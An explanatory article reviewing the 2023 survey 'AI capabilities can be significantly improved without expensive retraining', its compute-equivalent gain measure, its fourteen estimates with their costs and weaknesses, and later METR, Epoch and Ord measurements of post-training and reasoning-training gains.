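# The 2023 study "AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining"

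## What did the study ask, and how does it measure gains and costs?

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (December 2023) surveys techniques that make a language model more capable after its initial training. Tom Davidson of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy wrote it with Jean-Stanislas Denain of UC Berkeley, Pablo Villalobos of Epoch, which tracks AI trends, and Guillem Bas of the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, which studies global catastrophic risks.

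Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and traditionally most expensive stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large dataset as the training program adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Researchers usually measure this effort by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the training takes. Fine-tuning is further training on much less data, often to bring out a particular skill. Inference is the use of the finished model, and every answer takes some compute. To compare models, researchers run them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule.

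Until 2023, people who forecast AI progress had mostly studied pretraining. They had measured how fast compute and datasets were growing, how quickly pretraining algorithms were improving, and how larger training runs improved benchmark scores. They had paid little attention to how models could be improved after pretraining. Many papers introduced a single technique and reported that it helped, but hardly anyone had compared many techniques. Davidson and colleagues did so, and concluded that most of them improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, with fine-tuning that typically cost less than 1% as much as pretraining.

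Their name for any such technique is a post-training enhancement, whether or not it changes the model's parameters. They sort the enhancements into five types:

- Tool enhancements teach a model to use outside programs, such as a calculator or a web browser.
- Prompting enhancements change the text that goes into the model, for example by adding a few solved problems or by asking it to reason step by step.
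- Scaffolding enhancements are programs around the model that structure its steps and pass information between copies of it. AutoGPT, which had GPT-4 write itself a list of sub-tasks and work through them, was the famous case in 2023.
- Solution choice enhancements have the model produce many candidate answers and then pick one, by majority vote or with a second model as judge.
- Data enhancements produce more or better material for fine-tuning. A model can write its own coding puzzles, for instance, and train on the solutions that run correctly.

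The borders are loose. Many scaffolds also generate several candidates and choose among them.

### The compute-equivalent gain

Is ten points more on a mathematics benchmark worth as much as ten points more on a multiple-choice knowledge test? The raw scores cannot settle it. Davidson and colleagues convert both into training compute, because research on scaling laws (the regular relation between a model's training compute and its performance) had found compute to be a good proxy for general capability. The procedure has four steps:

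1. Train a model with compute C, leave out the enhancement, and record its score p.
2. Record the score p* of a model trained with the same compute C that does have the enhancement.
3. Estimate C', the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to score p*.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain, or CEG, is C'/C.

All of this training should be compute-optimal, meaning that the developer splits the compute budget between model size and data to get the best score. Otherwise C is not the least compute needed to reach p, and the ratio is inaccurate.

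A CEG applies only to the benchmark used to measure it. A calculator might raise arithmetic scores as much as using 20 times the training compute would, but do nothing for reading comprehension, whereas the extra compute would improve scores on almost every benchmark. Davidson and colleagues state this limitation clearly and offer the CEG as a rough gauge of an enhancement's importance.

They also lacked the capacity to run their own evaluations, so they used scores that other researchers had published. These scores allow two main ways to estimate C'. If a small model with the enhancement beats a larger plain model, a plain model would need more training compute than the larger one used to match the enhanced model's score, so the ratio between the two models' training compute is a lower bound on the CEG. If scores are available for plain models at several sizes, one can fit a curve, usually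 a straight line of score against the logarithm of compute, and read C' off it.

### Two worked cases

*Toolformer* gives a lower bound on the gain. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search engine and a question-answering system. They had GPT-J annotate ordinary web text with possible calls to these tools. They then ran the calls, kept the ones whose results made the following words easier to predict, and fine-tuned GPT-J on the annotated text. After that, the model could call tools without being told when to use them.

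The comparison model is GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2020. Toolformer beat it on completing factual statements (33.8 against 26.8 on one set), on arithmetic word problems (40.4 against 14.0 on the ASDiv benchmark) and on questions about dates (27.3 against 0.8). GPT-J took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train and GPT-3 about 3.1 × 10^23, or 20.7 times as much, so Davidson and colleagues put the CEG on these benchmarks above 20. GPT-3 stayed ahead on general question answering, so there they used OPT instead, a 66-billion-parameter model that Toolformer beat and that took about 7 times GPT-J's compute to train. On multilingual questions, where the translator should have helped, they saw no significant gain, which is a CEG of 1.

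The compute used for fine-tuning is calculated in a similar way. Fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps, each with 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens (word pieces), for a total of 262 million tokens. Training takes roughly 6 operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, and Davidson and colleagues round the model's size to 6 billion parameters. The total is therefore about 10^19 FLOP, which they give as roughly 0.1% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-J.

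The figure of 20 should be read with care. GPT-J and GPT-3 come from different developers and were trained on different data, so they differ in more than compute. On the date questions, plain GPT-J scored 3.9 and the larger GPT-3 only 0.8, so it makes little sense to ask how much more compute would have matched the calendar tool. On the arithmetic benchmark ASDiv, the fine-tuned model scored 14.8 with its tools switched off, slightly above GPT-3, so the same method would have produced a gain "above 20" without any tool use. The rise from 14.8 to 40.4 with tools on is better evidence of what the calculator added, but nobody has converted that rise into compute. The cost figure is also incomplete, since it covers the fine-tuning run but not the compute GPT-J used to annotate the text. Schick and colleagues report that this step can be wasteful, with more than a million documents yielding only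 a few thousand useful calculator calls.

The study fits a curve to measure the gain from a technique called process-based verification. In this technique, a model writes many solutions to a mathematics problem, a second model called the verifier rates them, and the system submits the one with the highest rating. A developer can train the verifier on outcomes, with one label for whether each practice solution is right overall, or on process, with a label for every step of the reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared the two at OpenAI and found that process labels made the better verifier. For the small models, Davidson and colleagues estimate that process labels raised the score by about 8 percentage points, from 52% with outcome labels.

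The CEG is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same 8-point gain. Lightman and colleagues also tried outcome-based verification with models built from GPT-4, whose pretraining took roughly 200 times as much compute as that of the small models. The score there was 72%, which is 20 points higher than with the small models. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, each point requires multiplying compute by 200^(1/20), or about 1.3, and 8 points require a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8.

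A straight line fits any two points, so these data cannot test the assumption behind the sum. According to the study's appendix, fitting a curve requires at least three scales. For the small models, Lightman and colleagues had the large GPT-4-based verifier label the steps instead of paying people to check them, so the 8 is for a small model that learned from a far larger one. The best outcome-based baseline learned from the same large verifier, so the comparison is still fair.

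### What counts as a cost

Davidson and colleagues count two costs, both in compute. The one-time cost is the compute needed to add the enhancement to a model, as a share of the model's pretraining compute. The inference cost is the factor by which the enhancement multiplies the compute used per answer. They put this factor at 1 for Toolformer, meaning no increase, and at about 200 for a verifier that must rate 100 candidate solutions. Somebody who wants to demonstrate a capability once will care about the one-time cost, because a single use takes little compute anyway, while a company with millions of users will care about the inference cost.

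The study's cost estimates leave out labour, hardware prices and the delay for the user. The researchers focused on compute because they could readily calculate it from published details and it bears on some of the governance questions that interested them. But the omitted labour can be substantial. For process-based verification, they estimate one-time compute of about 0.001% of pretraining, based on some 80 million tokens of fine-tuning against perhaps 10 trillion tokens for GPT-4. (The gain of 8 comes from the small models, not GPT-4.) That fine-tuning relied on 800,000 labels that people wrote by hand. Even at five seconds a label, this would take more than 1,100 hours of work, which a group that cannot afford pretraining may also be unable to afford.

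### Where the measure misleads

When several pairs of models yield a CEG on the same benchmark, Davidson and colleagues keep the highest. This is reasonable for lower bounds. If one enhanced model beats plain models with 2, 9 and 26 times its compute, 26 is the most informative bound. But the pairs may also differ in the size of the enhanced model, and then the reported CEG comes from the size at which the technique happened to do best. Some exceptions limit this effect. For example, when a paper offers several unenhanced baselines, they use the strongest, which lowers the CEG.

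Davidson and colleagues are more worried about the choice of benchmarks. Inventors of a technique have an incentive to report the tests on which it does well, and they are more likely to publish a comparison with a larger model when it flatters the technique. Davidson and colleagues concede that their highest figures may reflect benchmarks on which extra compute does little. They reply that single estimates are noisy but many together are still informative, and that together they point to gains worth one or two orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. This reply addresses noise well but is weaker against selection, which pushes every estimate in the same direction and so does not average out. Many of the figures are lower bounds, which has the opposite effect, but the published scores are not enough to tell how large that effect is.

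The method also requires compute-optimal training, which the models in the source papers often lacked. Google's largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, was trained on too little data for its size. It therefore outscored the smaller PaLM models by less than it should have, which understates the benefit of extra compute and overstates the gain from any enhancement compared with it. The study repeated one of the affected estimates, for step-by-step prompting, with a different set of models and found much smaller gains.

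The CEG is sometimes meaningless. If more compute does not raise the plain model's score, no value of C' will reach p*, and a huge CEG may reflect the benchmark more than the enhancement. There is also nothing to compare if a plain model cannot attempt the task. One scaffold in the survey ran chemistry experiments through a liquid-handling robot, which a bare language model could not do with any amount of pretraining. Davidson and colleagues therefore give no CEG for many scaffolds. They suggest comparing agent designs with each other instead, though there was little data for this in 2023. They also argue that experiments can identify inflated CEGs, so that researchers can correct or drop them.

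### Gains that depend on scale

The four steps estimate how much extra compute a plain model would need to reach the enhanced model's score. Davidson and colleagues also mention an alternative they call equally valid, which is to estimate how much compute the enhancement saves in reaching the plain model's score. On a chart of score against the logarithm of compute, both quantities are horizontal distances between the plain curve and the enhanced one. The extra compute needed is measured at the enhanced score, p*, and the compute saved at the plain score, p. The two distances are equal when the curves are parallel.

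If the two performance curves are not parallel, the extra compute a plain model needs differs from the compute an enhanced model saves. For example, suppose a plain model scores 10·log10(C) and an enhanced one scores 15·log10(C), where C is compute. At C = 100, the plain model scores 20 and the enhanced model scores 30. A plain model would need C = 1,000 to score 30, so the extra compute needed is a factor of 10. An enhanced model needs only about C = 21.5 to score 20, so the compute saved is a factor of 100/21.5, or about 4.6. The first figure is more than double the second, even though the technique and models are the same. Both figures also grow with scale, reaching 100 and 21.5 at C = 10,000.

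*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) draws the same distinction for algorithmic progress in general. If progress only shifts the line relating capability to the logarithm of compute, the gain is the same at every scale, but if it changes the slope, the gain varies with scale. The gain from some enhancements clearly does vary. When Schick and colleagues gave tools to smaller models, those with 124 and 355 million parameters barely benefited, except from the Wikipedia search, and the benefit appeared only at around 775 million. Davidson and colleagues knew of such patterns. They calculated each CEG at the scale of the original experiment and declined to extrapolate.

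Later writers have applied the measure to pretraining algorithms, usually to mean compute saved. In Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), a CEG of 2 means reaching the same loss (the model's error in predicting text) with half the compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, a group mostly at MIT, made the CEG a function of compute in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025). They define f(C) so that a model trained with the new algorithm on compute C/f(C) performs as well as one trained with the old algorithm on compute C. In the example above, f(C) is the cube root of C. An ordinary CEG is the value of f at a single value of C.

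Their main case is the move from LSTMs, an older type of neural network for text, to Transformers, which today's language models use. They trained small models of both types and compared the compute each needed to reach the same loss. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less at a lenient threshold and 29 times less at a stricter one. Their fitted curves imply that this advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, and they extrapolate it to about 77 times at 2017 compute levels. Reverting several later refinements of the Transformer, or swapping the optimizer (the rule that updates the parameters during training), barely changed the slope of the curves, so a single number can describe the gain from each of these changes across compute levels.

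The extrapolations are fragile because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 training budgets, all the algorithms they consider give a total gain of 3,360 over LSTMs. Changing the gap between the fitted slopes by a quarter in either direction can lower that total to 485 or raise it to 35,860, even if the curve still matches their measurements at 10^16 FLOP. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* treats the bias towards large scale as a feature of the algorithms, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that developers found algorithms suited to large runs because they were scaling up, and might find others if compute stopped growing.

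Gundlach and colleagues found that CEGs do not simply multiply when improvements are combined. Improvements whose separate gains multiply to 21.7 gave a combined gain of 7.9. Davidson and colleagues had suspected something similar of post-training enhancements but had too little data to check. A CEG also depends on the baseline. The gain from mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network for each token, grows by about 63% a year when they are compared with LSTMs but stays constant at about 2 when they are compared with ordinary Transformers.

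Nobody has mapped training compute to the CEG of post-training enhancements. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, considers it rather likely that the important techniques give much larger gains at larger scale, but found no conclusive evidence for this and no work that does the mapping. Each figure in the 2023 survey therefore holds for models of about the size it was measured on, and most of those models were small even by 2023 standards.

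## What did the enhancements gain, and what did they cost?

Davidson and colleagues quantified fourteen cases, all using models trained between 2020 and 2023. The table gives the one-time compute required as a share of pretraining compute.

| Technique | Benchmark | CEG | One-time cost | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (several tools) | Facts, arithmetic, dates | > 20 | 0.1% | 1× |
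| WebGPT (web browser) | Long-form questions | > 13 | 0.01% | 1× |
| Retrieval from a text database | Next-word prediction, one dataset | > 43 | < 3.3% | < 1.1× |
| Few-shot prompting | SuperGLUE (language understanding) | > 26 | 0 | 5–50× |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Mostly reasoning tasks | > 9 | 0 | 10× |
| LATS (agent) | HumanEval (programming) | > 10 | 0 | 80× |
| Verification | GSM8K (school mathematics) | > 26 | 0.05% | 200× |
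| Process-based verification | Mathematics | 8 | 0.001% | 1× |
| AlphaCode's added techniques | Contest programming | 6 | 0.45% | < 2× |
| Minerva (cleaned data) | Two hard sets; two easier sets | > 67; 5 | 10% | 1× |
| Minerva with majority voting | The same | > 2,000; > 6 | 10% | > 64×; > 16× |
| Orca (larger model as teacher) | Broad range | 10 | 2.5% | 1× |
| Self-written coding puzzles | Programming | > 22 | 0.04% | 1× |
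| InstructGPT (human feedback) | Following instructions; some language tasks | > 3,900; > 130 | 0.31% | 1× |

These rows support the claim that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of pretraining. Of the eleven that involve fine-tuning, seven are below 1%, with a median of 0.31%. The exceptions are Minerva's two rows, Orca, and retrieval, where 3.3% is an upper bound. Prompting and scaffolding need no fine-tuning, but they usually multiply the cost of each answer by 10 to 100. In a summary for Epoch's website, Davidson and colleagues put the typical gain at 5 to 30 times and the highest inference cost at about 100 times, though their table lists 200 times for verification.

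The gains need more care than the costs, because the comparisons behind them differ a good deal.

### Tools

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. At each step, the model receives the question and the text of the current page, then issues one command, such as running a search, following a link or quoting a passage. After at most 100 commands, it writes an answer from the passages it quoted. The training data included about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser.

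The CEG of 13 measures the gain from extra demonstrations rather than from the browser, because every model in that comparison could browse. Davidson and colleagues saw that an eightfold increase in demonstrations improved answers more than moving from a 13-billion-parameter model to a 175-billion one. The trends that Nakano and colleagues report support this by a small margin. Each doubling of the demonstrations added 0.13 to a predicted human rating and each doubling of parameters added about 0.09, so eight times the data adds 0.39 and the larger model adds 0.34. The inference cost of 1× also applies only to this comparison between browsing models, since a browsing model may need dozens of calls where plain GPT-3 needs one.

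A second figure for WebGPT, above 220, comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The smallest browsing model, choosing the best of four answers, beat plain GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters. But larger plain GPT-3 models do not give a higher share of truthful and informative answers on this benchmark, so the figure is weak evidence of how much the browser helped.

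With retrieval, a simpler tool, the model looks up stored passages similar to its current text and uses them to predict what comes next. On one dataset, a 172-million-parameter model with retrieval beat one 43 times its size that lacked it, but retrieval brought almost no improvement on two of the other three datasets.

### Prompting and scaffolding

Few-shot prompting means putting some solved examples into the prompt. On SuperGLUE, a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 with examples beat the 175-billion-parameter version without them, which gives the CEG of 26. On two other benchmarks, the CEG was about 2. A single example was enough to produce the SuperGLUE result. One example can hardly teach a model to understand language, so it may mostly have shown the model what form of answer the task required.

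In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote out the reasoning in each example so that the model would also produce intermediate steps before its answer. This raised the 62-billion-parameter PaLM's score on GSM8K from 9.6% to 29.9%, while the 540-billion-parameter PaLM scored 17.9% without this prompting. Google trained both models on the same 780 billion tokens, so the larger one took about nine times as much training compute, in proportion to its size.

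Davidson and colleagues list this gain from chain of thought for "many benchmarks", which is generous. Wei and colleagues tested ten arithmetic and commonsense benchmarks, and the 62-billion-parameter model with chain of thought beat the plain 540-billion-parameter model on three of them. On two others, chain of thought lowered the smaller model's score. A toy task, joining the last letters of words, gave a gain above 67. Most models below 10 billion parameters did worse with chain of thought than without it.

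The PaLM comparison also favors the technique, because the 540-billion-parameter model was trained on too little data for its size. By the rule of thumb that Davidson and colleagues use elsewhere, the best use of its compute would have been a model of about 130 billion parameters trained on 3.2 trillion tokens, four times PaLM's number. Against such a model, the gain might have been below 9.

In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues repeat the estimate with 52- and 175-billion-parameter models that they expect to be less undertrained. On seven of eight tasks, the gain falls to between 1.2 and 2. On the eighth, AQuA, the larger plain model did worse than the smaller one, so the estimate is meaningless. The tasks were also less mathematical than those in the first estimate, so the lower gains could reflect the better-trained models, the different tasks, or both. The new estimate also rests on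 a line through only two model sizes. Still, a gain of 1.2 to 2 is small if each answer takes ten times the compute.

Wei and colleagues had suggested that chain of thought helps most on hard multi-step problems where larger models improve only slowly. Slow improvement with size also produces a high CEG, so CEG overstates the benefit of chain of thought most on the problems where it helps most.

The survey's one usable number for scaffolding comes from LATS, an agent that searches a tree of possible actions. On programming problems, LATS writes several versions of the code, runs tests on them, has the model reflect on the failures, and explores further from the most promising attempts. With five candidates at each of eight levels and two model calls per candidate, it needs about 80 times the compute of a single answer. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4 with ordinary few-shot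 prompting, though GPT-4 used about ten times as much training compute by outside estimates. On a question-answering benchmark, a line through two points gives a CEG of 400, which Davidson and colleagues call very uncertain and leave out of their table.

The study gives no compute-equivalent gain (CEG) for two other scaffolds, Tree of Thoughts and Parsel. Tree of Thoughts has the model propose and rate partial solutions, and uses over 100 times the compute of one chain of thought. Parsel splits a programming task into small functions and tests combinations of them. It solved 25.5% of a set of coding problems, of which earlier systems had solved at most 14.5%.

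### Choosing among many answers

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced the verification method that process labels later improved. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on 7,500 school mathematics problems, had it write 100 solutions to each, and trained a verifier to predict which solutions reached the right final answer. With 6 billion parameters and 100 candidate solutions to choose from for each new problem, this system slightly outscored a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters. Adding candidates improved results up to about 400, after which the system increasingly picked wrong solutions that the verifier had mistakenly rated highly.

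The large saving implied by the CEG of 26 excludes the compute used at inference. The verifier is as large as the model that writes the solutions, so generating 100 solutions and rating each one takes about 200 times as much compute as generating a single answer. Since 200 times 6 billion parameters is 1,200 billion, the small system uses about seven times as much compute per answer as the 175-billion-parameter model.

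To estimate how many answers it takes to use up the compute saved on training, we assume that both models train on 300 billion tokens and that each answer is 200 tokens long. We also assume 6 operations per parameter for each training token and 2 for each token a model writes or rates.

- Pretraining takes 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP for the large model and 0.11 × 10^23 for the small one, a saving of about 3.04 × 10^23.
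- An answer takes 4.8 × 10^14 FLOP with the small system and 0.7 × 10^14 with the large model, an extra 4.1 × 10^14.
- Dividing the saving by the extra cost gives about 740 million answers.

This calculation leaves out the compute for reading the question and for training the verifier, which is tiny by comparison. It is also based on the hardware running equally efficiently in both cases. A research group will never ask 740 million questions, so it would still save compute overall. A service that answers ten million questions a day would use up the saving in under eleven weeks. The compute per answer would be equal at about 15 candidates, but the CEG of 26 comes from a test with 100.

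AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, generates thousands of programs for each problem, discards those that fail the example tests and submits ten of the rest. Its developers added six techniques to this process. A 300-million-parameter model with all six solved 7.5% of problems, while a 1-billion-parameter model with none of them solved 6.7%, despite having taken about six times as much compute to train.

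Davidson and colleagues classify this as solution choice, but five of the six techniques change how the model learns from its fine-tuning data. The sixth chooses among solutions by grouping programs according to how they behave on extra tests and submitting one from each of the ten largest groups. With 1,000 candidates, adding it lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's score from 12.4% to 12.2%, so the gain of 6 seems to come from better fine-tuning. The 0.45% in the table is the estimated compute used to train the model that writes the extra tests.

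### Better data for fine-tuning

In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) made Minerva by further training PaLM models on 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and web pages, keeping the mathematical notation that ordinary text cleaning often strips out. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, from 1.5% to 14.1%. Plain PaLM scored 8.8% with 540 billion parameters, over 67 times as many, so the CEG is above 67. The 8-billion-parameter Minerva reached 25.4% when it generated 256 solutions per problem and submitted the most common answer.

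Davidson and colleagues also fitted a line to the plain PaLM scores, which produced the survey's most extreme number, a CEG of 1,200,000 for Minerva with voting. Plain PaLM gained about 4 points for every tenfold increase in compute, so going from 1.5% to 25.4%, a gain of 24 points, would take six tenfold increases. But no plain PaLM model scored above 8.8%, so most of that line is extrapolation. If the line held, plain pretraining would need around 5 × 10^28 FLOP to reach 25.4%, more than 2,000 times the common estimate for GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues say that some of the fitted gains look implausibly high, but their main table still lists "> 2000" for the hard benchmarks, based on the same kind of fit.

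The estimate of Minerva's extra compute is uncertain too. The 10% figure comes from the chip time for the 540-billion-parameter model, while the gain of 67 is for the 8-billion-parameter model. Lewkowycz and colleagues trained the smaller model on a further 164 billion tokens, equal to 21% of its pretraining tokens. This is more like a longer pretraining run on better text than a small addition.

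A model can also produce its own fine-tuning data. In one project, models wrote coding puzzles and solutions, a Python interpreter checked the solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned the models on the correct ones. With 100 attempts per problem, this improved a 125-million-parameter model more than switching to a model 22 times its size did. The baseline had not been fine-tuned on code, so any coding practice would have produced some of the gain. Checking the solutions made a large difference in a separate experiment, where a small model learned from a larger model's solutions. The small model's score rose from 7.5% to 21.5% with unchecked solutions and to 38.2% with checked ones.

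InstructGPT is an early version of what became standard practice for chatbots. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 human examples of following instructions. It then trained a reward model to predict which of several answers people prefer, and used reinforcement learning to make the model produce answers that the reward model rates highly. Judged by human preference, the first step was worth more than a 30-fold increase in model size and the second more than a 130-fold increase. The 3,900 is the product of the two. (A footnote in the study multiplies 4 by 130 instead and gets 520.)

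There is some justification for multiplying the gains, because the second was measured on top of the first. But the product implies that the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT matches a plain model of about 5 trillion parameters, and nobody had tested a plain model above 175 billion. The measure is also what the reinforcement learning optimised. On three ordinary language benchmarks, the 1.3-billion InstructGPT beat the 175-billion GPT-3, a gain above 130, but on many others there was little or no gain.

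### Do the gains combine?

The highest figures in the survey come from combinations of enhancements, such as Minerva with voting, but Davidson and colleagues suspected that combining enhancements brings diminishing returns. They lacked the data to check, although two of their sources contain small tests of this.

In one test, the gains from two enhancements roughly added together. The 540-billion-parameter PaLM scored 56.5% on GSM8K. Cleaned data raised this to 58.8%, and voting over 40 answers raised it to 74.4%. Using both raised it to 78.5%, slightly more than the separate gains would give if added. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, adding points is equivalent to multiplying compute-equivalent gains (CEGs). However, the cleaned data contributed little, so this is a weak test of whether gains combine this way.

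In other cases the gains overlap. Fine-tuning on practice problems from MATH raised the 8-billion-parameter PaLM's score from 1.5% to 5.6%, but it lowered Minerva's slightly, from 14.1% to 13.4%. With WebGPT, people preferred answers from the model with reinforcement learning to those from the version without it 58% of the time, and preferred the best of 64 samples 68% of the time. Using both was hardly better than sampling alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest that one reason is that both methods optimise against the same reward model. Three cases are limited evidence, but they fit the idea that gains add up when techniques supply different things and overlap when techniques use the same data or reward model.

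### Labour and teacher models

The table includes only the cost of compute, which for several techniques is probably not the main expense. Process-based verification, for example, relied on 800,000 hand-written labels. WebGPT's 0.01% figure leaves out the work of the people who recorded its 6,000 demonstrations and those who compared some 21,500 pairs of answers for its reward model. Cobbe and colleagues hired people to write the 8,500 problems in GSM8K. Verification didn't help when the training set was small, so a group that wanted the same gain in a new subject would need a comparable collection of problems.

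Orca's developers took a 13-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned it on millions of detailed explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, after which it roughly matched ChatGPT on a range of tests. Its CEG of 10 is the midpoint of a guessed range, since ChatGPT's training compute is unpublished and could be anywhere from 4 to 24 times Orca's. The 2.5% covers only the fine-tuning, and leaves out both Orca's pretraining and the training of the models it learned from. Orca's pretraining took about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, and GPT-4's took perhaps 250 times as much. OpenAI had already paid for GPT-4's training, so a developer who copies the method pays only for the teacher's answers. But somebody has to train the stronger model first, and the method cannot improve the strongest existing model, which has no better model to learn from.

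## Do later measurements confirm large gains at low cost?

Davidson and colleagues had to compare scores published by different teams for different models. In March 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, ran a more controlled experiment in which it kept the pretrained model fixed and varied only what was done after pretraining.

METR assembled 195 tasks in 12 families for agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task step by step. Some tasks involved building or repairing a web server, but question answering and reasoning made up 61% of the weighted score. Every GPT-4 agent ran on the same pretrained model. METR left out GPT-4 Turbo because it was probably built on a different one.

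The raw pretrained GPT-4, in a simple scaffold that let it run commands and Python code, solved 5% of the tasks. The version that OpenAI post-trained and released in June 2023 solved 30% in the same scaffold. METR then raised the score to 38% with better prompts, more tools and a reward model. The reward model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose the best of eight proposed actions at every step.

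OpenAI's post-training therefore added about as much as METR's best agent gained from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. METR's own 8-point gain was not statistically significant. Each score has a margin of error of 6 points either way. If the two errors are independent, the gain is 8 points plus or minus 8.5, which is consistent with anything from no gain to a gain of 16 points.

The company that owned the model achieved the large gain. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public interface, which let it supply examples to imitate but did not offer reinforcement learning. METR's gain may have been smaller because outsiders lack the access they need, or because a model that has already had competent post-training has less left to gain. The experiment does not show which explanation is right. The second would also matter for the 2023 survey, because many of the techniques there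 started from models with little or no tuning. Adding a scaffold can also make performance worse. AutoGPT and another public agent did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model.

METR warns that its numbers could be off in either direction. It spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 5% is probably too low and the estimate of OpenAI's contribution too high. It also chose some task families because a GPT-4 Turbo agent could solve part of them, which may exaggerate the differences between agents of roughly that strength. But METR skipped some obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the agent on human demonstrations. Few of its tasks involved dangerous skills, where OpenAI may have done less tuning and left more room for improvement.

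### The gain from reasoning training

In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first prominent model produced by reasoning training. In this kind of post-training, a model practises on problems, many with answers a computer can check, and reinforcement learning strengthens the chains of thought that lead to correct answers. In August 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training, using the same basic idea as the 2023 survey but a different curve.

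The researchers fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends, to the training compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models. In its simplest form, the curve is s = 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − m))), where s is the score as a fraction, x is the logarithm of training compute, and m and k set the curve's midpoint and steepness. Solving for x gives x = m + ln(s/(1 − s))/k. With the reasoning model's score as s, this gives the logarithm of the training compute at which the curve reaches that score, and that compute can be compared with the compute used to train the model's non-reasoning counterpart.

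A sigmoid fits benchmark scores better than a straight line because no score can exceed 100%. But it flattens near the top, so a small error in a high score causes a large error in the compute estimated from it. A one-point change in a score of 90% shifts the sigmoid's input, x, about 2.8 times as far as the same change at 50%.

Ho and Berg compared o1 with the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, a model without reasoning training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, o1 at its high setting had a CEG of about 9. They repeated the estimate on two mathematics benchmarks and with other OpenAI reasoning models, including o3, although o3 may have been built on the later GPT-4.1. They also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the assumption that the newer model was the older one plus reasoning training. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central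 value of around 10.

Epoch AI thinks reasoning training most likely added less than 20% to these models' training compute. The tenfold gain is similar to the typical gains in the 2023 survey, but the upper limit on added compute is about twenty times the survey's typical 1%. Even at 20%, the gain far outweighs the added compute.

Ho and Berg stress that the estimate is rough. The fitted curve does not account for improvements in pretraining algorithms. Later GPT models probably had better algorithms as well as more compute, so the curve attributes too much of their improvement to compute and may understate the gain from reasoning. Some test questions may also have leaked into training data. At the high end, the equivalent training run would be impossible because there is not enough text in the world.

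Reasoning training helps more widely than most of the techniques in the 2023 survey. The average improvement was essentially zero on about 10% of the benchmarks for which Epoch had suitable pairs of models, and more than 5 percentage points on most of the rest. The benchmarks where it helped least included a test of creative writing and one that asks where a photograph was taken. The writing result may be because stories are harder to check automatically than sums, but reasoning models did well on another open-ended test. Benchmarks tend to consist of questions with checkable answers, so the 10% probably understates how often reasoning training fails to help with ordinary work.

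Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* hints at a broader effect. It estimates that the best score on a combined index of benchmarks began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Reasoning models rose at roughly the same time, though the timing alone does not show that they caused the acceleration.

### Better training or longer answers?

A reasoning model also writes much more before it answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its "extended thinking" mode multiplied that number by a further 10 to 20. The gain may therefore come partly from the extra tokens and not only from the training.

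Epoch AI compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off, and attributed the improvement to training. It attributed the further improvement from turning thinking on to longer answers. The two contributions were roughly equal. These gains multiply, so an equal split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 from each.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, objected in October 2025 that the comparison is uneven, because the newer model's answers were longer even with thinking off. He used the same data to compare the models at equal length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so Ord extended that line down to the number of tokens Claude 3.5 Sonnet used. The gap between the line and the older model's actual score at that length is the gain from training, and the rest of the improvement comes with longer answers.

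| Benchmark | Total gain (points) | At equal length | With longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 34 | 6 | 28 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24 | 9 | 15 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 49 | 4 | 45 |

By this count, longer answers account for 63% to 92% of the gain. The line on Mock AIME, a mathematics contest, cannot remain straight as it approaches 100%, but Ord found that using a sigmoid instead still made the gain at equal length much smaller than the gain from longer answers.

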